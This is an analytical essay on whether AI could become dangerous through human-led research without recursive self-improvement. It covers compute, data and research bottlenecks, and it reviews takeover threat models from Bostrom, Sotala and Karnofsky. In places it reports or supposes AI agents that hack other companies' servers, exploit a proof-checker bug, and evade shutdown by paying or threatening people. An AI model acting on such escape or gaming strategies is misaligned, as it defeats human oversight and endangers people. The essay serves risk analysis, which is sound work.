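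They estimated a median of 4 years to reach an AI that matches the best human researchers at every part of AI research, with a 15% chance that the superhuman coder would already be that good. They expected another 19 years to reach an AI vastly better than any human at AI research, and 95 more to reach superintelligence. Their 80% ranges were 1.5 to 10 years for the first step, 2.3 to 380 years for the second, and 2.4 to a million years for the last.

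The 19-year figure assumes that it takes about 10 years' worth of research, at 2025 levels of effort, to build an AI as good as a company's median researcher, and another 5 to match the company's best. Total research therefore grows by a factor of 1.5 between the two. The next milestone is defined as a jump twice as big on a logarithmic scale, so total research has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years' worth to about 34, a difference of 19. If matching the best researcher took 10 more years instead of 5, the same calculation would give 60 years.

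Progress under the freeze follows a similar pattern. The first 10 ECI points take about 3 years, the next 10 about 16, and the 10 after that about 72. Both calculations assume that each further step requires total research to grow by some factor, so their similarity isn't independent support for the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland also acknowledge they relied heavily on intuition.

If the median estimates are roughly right, a fixed group of people with fixed hardware would need more than a century to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. This is weaker evidence that superintelligence requires recursive self-improvement than it looks, because the forecast assumes that research effort never grows, and it has been growing very quickly.

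The three medians add up to 118 years of research, though this total is rough because medians don't strictly add. If research effort grew by a factor of 1.5 each year, as in the slowdown, people would do that much research in about ten years. Even if λ were 0.5, so that extra researchers got in each other's way much more, it would take about sixteen years.

The main reason to think that unaided research could go a long way is that very hard problems matter less if the number of people and chips working on them keeps growing exponentially. If research effort grew by about 50% a year, a million years of research at the starting pace would take only 32 years. But by then effort would have to be about 400,000 times what it was at the start, so the argument works only as long as companies can keep finding more people, chips and money.

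Kokotajlo and Lifland have since replaced their forecast with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because they now expect AI to speed up research less before that point. If they are right, people will have to do more of the work needed to automate coding.

### When revenue buys chips

The growth in chips depends partly on how good AI is, which the analysis so far has left out. A company with a more capable model earns more money, which it spends on more chips to train a better one. This feedback loop is not recursive self-improvement, because no AI does any of the research. A phone company has a similar loop when it uses its profits to design the next phone.

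AI companies can also spend extra revenue on chips for human researchers' experiments, and more users can provide more training data. Cunningham and colleagues show that if such feedback loops are strong enough, progress can accelerate by itself even when AI contributes nothing to research. They think these loops are already operating in AI companies.

They leave measuring the strength of the loops to future work, but their other figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose a company's budget grows by 1%, it buys 1% more chips for both training and experiments, and experiments account for half of its research spending. Its research effort rises by 0.5%, so with a return of 1, its algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by 0.5%. Effective compute therefore rises by 1.5%, which adds about 0.1 ECI points. For progress to accelerate without any other help, that 0.1 points must bring in at least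 another 1% of budget, so each ECI point must increase the budget by at least about 10%.

Recent growth has been near that level. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year while the frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year, which works out to 8% revenue growth per point. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year, or about 10% per point. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

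However, this probably overstates the loop, because it attributes all of the growth to better models. Companies also found new customers for the models they already had, and much of the money they spend comes from investors betting on future profits. Chip prices will also rise if every company tries to buy more chips at once.

The loop looks much weaker in the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. AI companies can grow for a while by taking a larger share of other companies' spending, but they can't keep growing indefinitely unless AI makes the economy bigger.

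Even so, keeping AI out of research wouldn't guarantee slow or steady progress. If better models kept bringing in enough money, an AI company with only human researchers could experience the boom rather than the slowdown.

### Three routes to superintelligence

A growth model can't show what a superintelligent system would look like, or whether gaining more ECI points would ever produce one. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence. By AGI, they mean AI at about the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. One route is recursive self-improvement. The others are more scaling, a new approach to AI, and large numbers of AIs working together.

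All of these routes start from AGI, so people would have to build that first. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that current methods need additions to reach AGI, such as a way for models to keep learning after training. Epoch AI recently tested six leading models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard it expects of employees.

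The simplest route is to keep scaling up compute, data and parameters. If intelligence is largely a matter of searching through possibilities, more compute should increase it by allowing more search. Chess programs, for example, play better with more computing power.

Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess. The big gains came from better ways to decide which possibilities to examine. Scaling therefore still needs good algorithms, but this doesn't mean AI has to invent them.

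They also see no theoretical reason for progress to stop at human level. One formal measure of intelligence, the Legg–Hutter score, is an agent's average performance across every task that a computer could in principle simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more. The agent with the highest possible score would need unlimited computation, but practical programs can approximate it more closely as they get more compute. However, crude approximations need enormous amounts of extra compute for each small improvement, so better systems could be possible in theory but require too much compute to be practical.

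Scaling also makes existing AI cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold annual reduction, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and slightly under $1,000 in ten.

The estimate assumes that algorithms keep improving at about the recent rate, which already includes some help from AI. If algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.5 a year, as in the slowdown, and hardware improved at the same rate, the same job would cost about $300,000 after ten years. The cost would fall much less than in the original estimate, but a great many organisations could still afford a job that only a few companies can afford today.

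**New paradigms.** People might also find a fundamentally different approach to AI. Genewein and colleagues mention chips that work more like brains, training that relies on reinforcement learning from the start, and systems with explicit internal models of the world. They expect researchers to look harder for such alternatives if current methods reach a limit.

A breakthrough of this kind would be very hard to predict. The Jones model assumes smooth progress, which is reasonable when progress comes from many small improvements, as most efficiency gains have. But the change in the ECI trend after the first reasoning models suggests that a new method can change how much capability companies get from each unit of compute. Genewein and colleagues would call reasoning models an evolution of the current paradigm, so a paradigm shift could have a larger effect.

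Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30% chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher would require a scientific advance, such as a way for AI to learn from much less data. Even then, they guessed that human researchers with fixed hardware would need about five years, because people had overcome many similar obstacles in the previous decade. This estimate seems reasonable for the kinds of problems researchers already understand, but less reliable for problems nobody has identified yet.

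A single AGI might be no smarter than an ordinary person, but a company could run millions of copies of it. Each copy could start with everything the original had learned, work much faster than a human, and share new knowledge with the others. Genewein and colleagues compare this to a research institute that solves problems no individual scientist could. They suggest that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management.

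This is the strongest of the three arguments that a dangerous system wouldn't need RSI, because it doesn't depend on further progress in the individual models. Once people had built an AGI that was cheap enough to run, they could get something much more powerful by buying chips to run many copies. But a million AGIs might not be superintelligent. Human organisations benefit from people with different skills and perspectives, and copies of one model may all make the same mistakes. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that this lack of diversity could cut the productivity of an AI research team by 5% to 75%.

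Some evidence also suggests that spending more on the same AI quickly stops helping. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly. This result comes from a single task and from agents well short of AGI, so better agents may not have the same problem. Still, it suggests that a million copies of an AI might not get as much research done as a million human researchers.

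In practice, any of these routes would be hard to keep separate from RSI. Genewein and colleagues expect progress on several of them at once. They think even an AGI no better than people at AI research would probably do a lot of it, because a company could run so many copies at such high speed. To avoid RSI, a company with a million AI workers would have to choose not to let any of them work on the next model.

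## What could stop human-led progress before it became dangerous?

In the scenarios above, companies at least kept the people and chips they had, and extra effective compute kept making models more capable. Sceptics doubt both assumptions. Chips, money, data or good ideas might run out, or models trained on human work might not get far beyond the level of that work. Premise 1 would still be true if such an obstacle only delayed human-led research by ten years. It is false only if an obstacle stops that research before it reaches superhuman ability in even one dangerous domain.

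### Chips and money

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. A company can temporarily make its biggest training run grow faster than the chip supply by giving that run a larger share of its chips. In a discussion of AI in 2040, a speaker at Epoch AI expected growth in training compute to slow within about two years, and thought it had probably fallen below fivefold a year already. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would be much closer to the slowdown scenario than to the boom.

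The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak processing speed rose only 2.6-fold. The added capacity helps human-led research, because reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model on practice tasks. It would also let a company run more copies of a finished system. But the gap came mostly from one generation of Nvidia chips. Going from an H200 to a GB300 multiplied this kind of capacity by eight, and Epoch AI expects the next step to multiply it by only about 2.2.

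Some of the recent growth in AI chip production can't be repeated. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains that before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips quickly. Further growth needs new factories and machines. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel expects ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips, to be the main constraint by 2030.

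Money could run out first. Patel's firm forecast that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft would together invest about $600 billion in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, those four and Oracle were on track, by the third quarter of that year, to invest more than their operations bring in, so further growth depends increasingly on lenders and investors. If $600 billion a year kept growing 2.5-fold annually, as spending on AI hardware has recently, it would pass $100 trillion in less than six years, which is nearly the world economy's entire annual output. Cunningham and colleagues call this the possibility that companies "run out of GDP".

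Investors might lose patience well before that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million and of the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion, while many businesses still struggle to use AI successfully. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that investors prefer to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to see returns before committing more. Bigger projects take longer to build, so the wait before each new commitment grows. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

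One reply is that the spending might keep paying for itself. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) presents a model in which training budgets can grow exponentially and stay profitable, provided that hardware or training efficiency also keeps improving exponentially and data doesn't run short. That could reassure investors, but companies still couldn't spend more than the economy produces.

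A better reply is that progress would continue after spending levelled off, because chips would still get cheaper. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that growth in the compute of training systems would then fall from 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold. Their compute might grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, then take until 2050 to grow that much again. Despite this severe slowdown, another 2,000-fold increase in training compute would add about 49 points on the ECI slope used earlier, even with no better algorithms. That is more than the 32 points the frontier gained between June 2024 and June 2026.

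### A forecast with less compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in compute would do to METR's *time horizon*, the length of software task that an AI completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If Y is the time horizon, A algorithmic efficiency, T training compute and E the compute for experiments, their model is:

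Y = F(A · T)

Ȧ ∝ E^λ · A^(1−β)

The first equation makes the time horizon depend on effective compute. The second is the Jones equation with experimental compute in place of research labour, so in the long run A grows λ/β times as fast as E. Suppose training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, and a 1% rise in effective compute always lengthens the time horizon by γ%. Then:

growth rate of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of compute

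If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues left AI systems that do research out of these equations, partly for simplicity, and they acknowledge that this rules out a self-sustaining acceleration by assumption. The omission is useful here because it makes the result a forecast of progress without RSI.

To test whether γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms barely change. A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well (an R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after correcting for how efficiently each model used its compute), with some levelling off among the largest models.

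The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending to 2030, in which compute stays close to its trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. An AI with a 50% chance of completing a month-long task arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the levelling off is real, even week-long tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, because halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%.

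At OpenAI, compute and the time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate. If that relationship held and compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, the time horizon would double about every two years, and AI would take about twelve years to go from week-long tasks to year-long ones. Two model families and a set of software tasks are weak evidence for a twelve-year forecast. Still, in this model scarce compute delays dangerous systems but doesn't prevent them.

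### Data

Companies are enlarging their models much faster than people write new text. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of suitable training text this decade, though images and especially video could last longer. Models can generate as much text as developers want, but there is some evidence that a model repeatedly trained on its own unfiltered output stops improving or gets worse.

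Developers can get around this by letting a model use extra computation on a problem, keeping its best answers and training the next model on those, so that the new model starts out performing close to the old one's best. They can also build reinforcement-learning environments, which consist of a task, the tools to attempt it and an automatic score. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, for example, learned from a very large set of tasks generated by a program.

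Cunningham and colleagues discuss an argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress has been progress in data. They think better filtering of pretraining text is probably a one-time gain, but that companies may find it easier to keep producing data for later stages of training. If Millidge is right, running out of human text would slow progress, but companies would have more control over their data supply than the phrase "data wall" suggests.

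But someone has to design the environments. The research is still human-led if people design them or write programs that generate tasks. Cunningham and colleagues expect that AI could help design future environments, and once AI decides what the next model should practise, it is doing part of the research. A company that refused this help would need many more people. The shortage of human text would also matter less in fields such as programming and hacking, where a computer can score attempts automatically. Even in politics, where such scores are harder to get, a company with hundreds of millions of users can learn a lot about persuasion from their reactions.

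### Ideas

Even with enough chips and data, the fishing-out effect in the growth model would remain. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured it in other industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so keeping up Moore's law, a doubling of transistor counts every two years, took about 18 times as much research effort. Thorstad uses this finding in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He also cites drug development, where a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

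AI looks worse than semiconductors on this measure. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort produced roughly five doublings in transistor count. In AI, with the return to research of 1 estimated earlier, each doubling of effort produces one doubling of efficiency. Chipmakers could sustain Moore's law by expanding research about 7% a year, while AI companies have had to triple their research effort every year to keep efficiency tripling.

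That growth can't last if it has to come from people. A company with 5,000 staff that tripled its workforce every year would have more than 10 million after seven years. Chips can make up part of the difference, but the limits already described apply to them.

Genewein and colleagues have a strong reply to this objection for AI research in general. Training 18 times as many human researchers takes years and costs a lot, but a company with capable AI researchers could run 20 times as many copies within hours by taking chips away from other work. Human-led research can't expand this way, so it faces the full effect of ideas getting harder to find. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect the boom to end, but a weaker reason to expect progress to stop, since semiconductors improved exponentially for four decades while research productivity fell.

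### Algorithms that need scale

The growth model treats algorithms and compute as separate inputs, so a better algorithm helps by the same factor at any scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions responsible.

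They first took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and removed newer components one at a time to see how much extra compute it needed. Most components had cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped, so their combined effect was smaller than their separate effects suggested. Multiplying the separate gains since the LSTM, an older type of network, predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, such as better data, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

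Next they trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. They then extrapolated to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023, which was less than the top models used. At that scale, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, and that dividing compute better between model size and training data reduced it by another factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements that work at any scale bring the total to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total.

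Gundlach and colleagues argue that most gains in efficiency came from rare changes in design whose value grew as companies bought more chips. The more common view, which Genewein and colleagues share, is that efficiency comes from a steady accumulation of small improvements. The choice of baseline affects how large the gains appear. A series of ever larger modern models seems to gain 63% in efficiency each year when compared with an LSTM, but nothing when compared with an ordinary Transformer, because every model in the series uses the same algorithm.

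Cunningham and colleagues consider it settled that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales. That does seem well supported, but the size of the effect is less certain. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the figure of 352 relies on extrapolating far beyond that size. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. By one estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, reasoning improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, but it requires more computation for every answer.

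The extreme example mentioned earlier, in which progress eventually stops on a fixed number of chips, comes from a formula that Cunningham and colleagues use. Let C be capability, in arbitrary units. The conventional assumption is C = A · T. They replace it with:

C = min(A, T) · T

min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms raise capability only until A equals T. After that, the company needs more compute to benefit from further improvements.

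| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | A · T | min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 400 |

If training compute stays at 10, capability can never exceed T², or 100, however good the researchers are. The same limit applies to AI researchers, so a halt in compute growth would not be a reason to think that RSI could succeed where people failed.

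As the last row shows, if a company has algorithms to spare, doubling its compute quadruples capability. A long pause in chip supply could therefore end in a sudden jump in capability. That seems unlikely on a large scale, because researchers would struggle to recognise such algorithms during the pause. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention with great value in large runs may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in small ones.

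Nobody thinks the formula is literally true. Researchers who expected no more chips might look for algorithms that suit small runs. Slow growth in compute is also very different from none, since even in the extreme case capability rises with the square of T. Scale dependence is a serious objection to premise 1 only if something holds training compute nearly constant for a long time, such as a war over chip factories or an enforced international limit.

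### Is there a ceiling near human level?

All of these obstacles would slow progress, but a ceiling on AI ability would stop it regardless of time or money. The essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives two reasons to suspect one. Language models learn from material that people wrote, which seems unlikely to take them past human ability. Raw intelligence might also become much harder to increase beyond roughly our level, as the number of facts and connections to keep track of grows. The essay compares this to rocketry, where reaching orbit would be nearly impossible if Earth were even moderately larger. This second reason is only a possibility, and the essay doesn't explain why the difficulty should begin near human level.

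Genewein and colleagues describe a more specific limit, the *abstraction barrier*, which they credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Today's models inherit concepts such as force and causality from human writing. They may be very good at combining these concepts but unable to form new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton, would arrive at general relativity. If the barrier exists, AI might be superhuman only in speed and memory, and would have to discover new concepts through slow interaction with the physical world.

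The thought experiment shows that new concepts take a lot of time and work to form, but not that machines can't form them. No single person from before Newton's time would have arrived at general relativity either. It took centuries, better instruments and many people building on one another's work. Premise 1 also may not depend on new concepts. Someone who finds a security hole, or combines known techniques into a better weapon, usually works with existing ideas. Genewein and colleagues also allow that large groups of AIs might go far beyond human level even if the barrier limits each one.

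There are good reasons to think that human level is not a barrier to AI progress. Language models are trained to predict text, which can be harder than writing it. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper, for example, requires predicting how the experiment turned out, which the scientists didn't know until they ran it. Reinforcement learning then rewards whatever works, whether or not any person would have thought of it. AlphaZero surpassed the best human players this way, without learning from their games.

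The results of 2026 are strong evidence against a general ceiling. Systems from OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Genewein and colleagues describe, among other examples, an AI that found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, each of which could give an ordinary user greater control over a computer. AI helped develop these systems, but that doesn't weaken the evidence, because the supposed ceiling comes from the training data and would apply whoever did the research. The results don't show that AI can get equally far beyond people where nobody can check the answer. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* predicted that generative AI would level off well short of superhuman general intelligence, and it could still be right about generality.

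The difficulty of checking answers could limit progress, which is a particular problem for human-led research because people judge the results. Once a model is better than its evaluators, they may not be able to tell an improvement from a clever mistake. Automatic checks can fail too. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick.

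This is a bigger problem for general intelligence than for most of the abilities that premise 1 requires. People can see that an attack on a computer worked without understanding it. They can also measure how persuasive a message is by counting the donations or votes it produces. They can keep improving a system on such measures long after they stop understanding how it succeeds.

### Thorstad's critique

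Thorstad makes the most thorough case against explosive growth in AI, but much of it doesn't concern human-led research. The case is against the *singularity hypothesis*, the claim that self-improving AIs will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may get close to human intelligence.

Thorstad first objects that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. Premise 1 involves no acceleration, so only believers in RSI bear this burden of proof. Another philosopher, David Chalmers, held that more intelligent designers always produce proportionately more intelligent systems, and his evidence was the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that a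 single example from the early days of computing can't show that the pattern will continue through many rounds of self-improvement. This objection doesn't apply to human-led research either, because the designers don't become more intelligent.

Bottlenecks are a bigger obstacle to recursive self-improvement than to human-led progress. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster, which is far too slow to fit years of progress into a weekend. Human-led research already moves at the speed of its slowest steps, and predictions about it don't depend on it becoming a thousand times faster.

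Falling research productivity and physical limits apply to any research, but Thorstad's argument from them is strongest against human-led progress, which can't compensate with millions of AI researchers. Thorstad notes that most forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade or think it already has. Once budgets level off, compute would still grow 1.4-fold a year, but that growth would end too if chips got neither faster nor cheaper.

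Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. A study by Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The same pattern applies to human-led research, but the forecasts above already account for it, since the ECI rises with the logarithm of effective compute. Linear gains can also lead to superhuman ability. Chess programs gained a fairly steady number of rating points a year, which took them from losing to strong amateurs to beating every human player.

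Thorstad accepts that falling productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". The singularity hypothesis requires far more progress than that, but Premise 1 might not if a system moderately better than the best human experts at hacking or weapons design would already be dangerous.

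## How capable, and how far ahead, would a system have to be?

Whether a system only moderately better than the best human experts would be dangerous depends on how much harm we count as a catastrophe and on what everyone else could do to stop it.

### Ruling the world or wrecking it

The term *decisive strategic advantage*, for an advantage that permits complete world domination, comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Sotala considered this bar too high, because an AI could cause a catastrophe without ruling anything, for example by launching an attack that killed most of humanity and destroyed the AI as well. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala proposed the term *major strategic advantage* for an advantage large enough to "pose a catastrophic risk to human society". A catastrophe in this sense seriously damages human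 well-being worldwide and kills at least ten million people.

Far more systems could kill ten million people than could dominate the world. To dominate the world, an AI would have to defeat every opponent, stop new ones from arising, and keep power stations and chip factories running afterwards, while killing ten million people might take only one successful attack. Sotala notes that an actor with ordinary human intelligence could start a world war if it controlled a country's nuclear arsenal.

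The lower bar also affects when an AI might act. Sotala points out that competition could lead an AI that wanted to rule the world to act before it was sure of winning. Suppose its chance of success is 5% now, and it expects a rival AI to reduce that to 1% within a year. If it cares only about success, it should act now. It would probably fail, but a failed attempt could still kill millions of people, and the turmoil could leave governments less able to deal with the next dangerous system.

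An AI that depends on people has a reason not to attack them. In the 2016 post on takeoff speed, Sotala observed that destroying civilisation would be self-defeating for an AI that ran on electricity from human-run power stations and couldn't run its own. It would first need some ability to rebuild, unless it expected people to shut it down anyway. This reason for restraint will weaken as companies automate more of the infrastructure. It also doesn't apply to a human group that uses AI as a weapon and doesn't care what happens afterwards.

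### Superpowers and crucial capabilities

Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take over. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes them roughly as follows:

| Superpower | Use in a takeover |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals despite opposition |
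| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating weapons and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest |

Of Bostrom's six superpowers, only intelligence amplification is recursive self-improvement. But he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so an AI that was the best hacker in the world wouldn't qualify on that basis alone.

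Bostrom also argued that an AI could use one superpower to gain others. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research could give itself social skills. A reader in the group's discussion suggested the reverse, that an AI with superhuman powers of manipulation could get human AI researchers to improve it, and that one good at hacking or business could raise the money to pay them. This would still be human-led research as long as those researchers chose the experiments.

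Turning one skill into another takes time, though, and other people may notice. Another reader imagined an AI that only traded shares and ended up with trillions of dollars. Someone replied that the world would close its stock markets before it let one trader become that dominant. That seems right for a skill whose effects are so visible, but a hacker can do a lot of damage before anyone notices the attack.

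The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised a more basic assumption, that a large gain in intelligence brings a similarly large gain in power. Brains grew much more before humans appeared than in the final step to humans, yet the earlier growth gave no animal anything like human power. An AI might therefore be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but without the kind of power humans have over other animals. Davis's argument is a good reason not to infer power from a general measure of intelligence such as the ECI, but it matters less if we already know that a particular skill is dangerous.

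Sotala calls the abilities an AI would need for a takeover *crucial capabilities*. The main examples are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. An AI with these abilities would be just as dangerous as a superintelligence, even if it were hopeless at everything else. In the book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, which the 2018 post introduces, Sotala says that crucial capabilities could emerge anywhere between today's narrow AI and full superintelligence.

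This is the right way to frame premise 1, but it doesn't give a threshold. As Sotala acknowledges, how good an AI must be at biological warfare depends on how good the world is at stopping outbreaks. Sotala quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argues that attackers usually exploit new technology first, that bureaucracy and law don't slow them down, and that destroying something is easier than protecting it. Yet Schneier adds that society mostly wins, because attackers can't do enough damage to bring it down. AI could change this by making each attack much more destructive.

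### Many copies of a human-level AI

Perhaps no individual AI would need to be superhuman at anything. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, by Holden Karnofsky, considers an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Once training ends, its owner can use the same chips to run copies:

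number of copies running for a year = training compute ÷ compute to run one copy for a year

Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the first such AI could run as several hundred million copies. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more chips. Karnofsky also expects them to find ways of running more copies on the same hardware, which would be recursive self-improvement, but the first several hundred million don't depend on that.

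The result depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. If a copy needed 100 times as much as Cotra's figures imply, there would be several million copies, still a huge workforce but no longer comparable in size to the human population. Reasoning models make this more realistic because they need extra computation for each answer.

*How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, a forum post, adds two reasons to worry about copies in particular. Copies would share values, so they might coordinate far better than any human army, and they might think much faster than people. The post's guess is that they could design technology to end the world before anyone trained a smarter model.

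One commenter objected that this is hardly human-level AI, because a population as large as humanity, running at computer speed with perfect coordination, is already a superintelligence. The commenter also saw no reason to assume that the copies would be fast, since the first human-level AI might run 50 times slower than a person for decades. At that speed, 300 million copies would together do as much thinking as 6 million people, but each would take seven weeks to do a day's work. They could plan an attack, but would struggle to react when people fought back.

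The owner could get this population just by buying chips, and what the copies could do with their numbers matters more than what we call them. Bostrom distinguished *speed*, *collective* and *quality* superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, a collective superintelligence is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts, while a quality superintelligence can do things that humans can't do at all. A hundred million copies could search a hundred million programs for security holes, or each deceive a different person. They would have less of an advantage on a problem that needs a single deep insight, or a series of experiments in which each depends on the last.

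People could also switch off the servers. Karnofsky replies that the copies might persuade, pay or threaten people into renting servers for them, or hide what they were doing on a company's own machines. In a test at OpenAI in summer 2026, AI agents unexpectedly gained access to the internet and hacked into another company's servers for days, so containment can fail. But running several hundred million copies takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, and a small group of escaped copies would lack the numbers that made the whole population dangerous.

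Karnofsky also doubts that a balance of power between AI systems would protect us, because the AIs could cooperate with one another if they all opposed humans. This argument depends heavily on premise 3, where Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that people keep building AIs that coordinate against humanity. That assumption is more plausible for copies of one model than for systems that rival companies have trained differently. If some of those systems remained on our side, the attackers would face opponents with the same skills and speed.

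### How much is a lead worth?

A sudden intelligence explosion could put one project far ahead of every rival. Human-led progress is more gradual, so many people conclude that no project could gain a decisive advantage. They argue that a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined to pull away.

Kokotajlo (2019) disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. Kokotajlo claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Kokotajlo then assumes, following Paul Christiano, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. A 30-year lead would then correspond to a lead of between about four months and three years.

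Kokotajlo argues that a project could get that far ahead by using everything its rivals publish and keeping its own discoveries secret. Suppose the leader among ten projects makes 12 discoveries a year and each of the others makes 10. If everyone publishes half, the leader can use 57 new discoveries a year and each rival 56, so after ten years the leader is only about two months ahead. If nobody publishes, the leader has 120 discoveries after ten years and each rival has 100, a two-year lead. The leader doesn't come close to out-innovating the other nine combined in either case.

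But if the nine rivals shared their work, they would have 900 discoveries to the leader's 120. Kokotajlo replies that AI research is hard to share because it depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a coalition is itself a project that might gain a decisive advantage. That is true, but a coalition of nine projects would at least spread control among more people.

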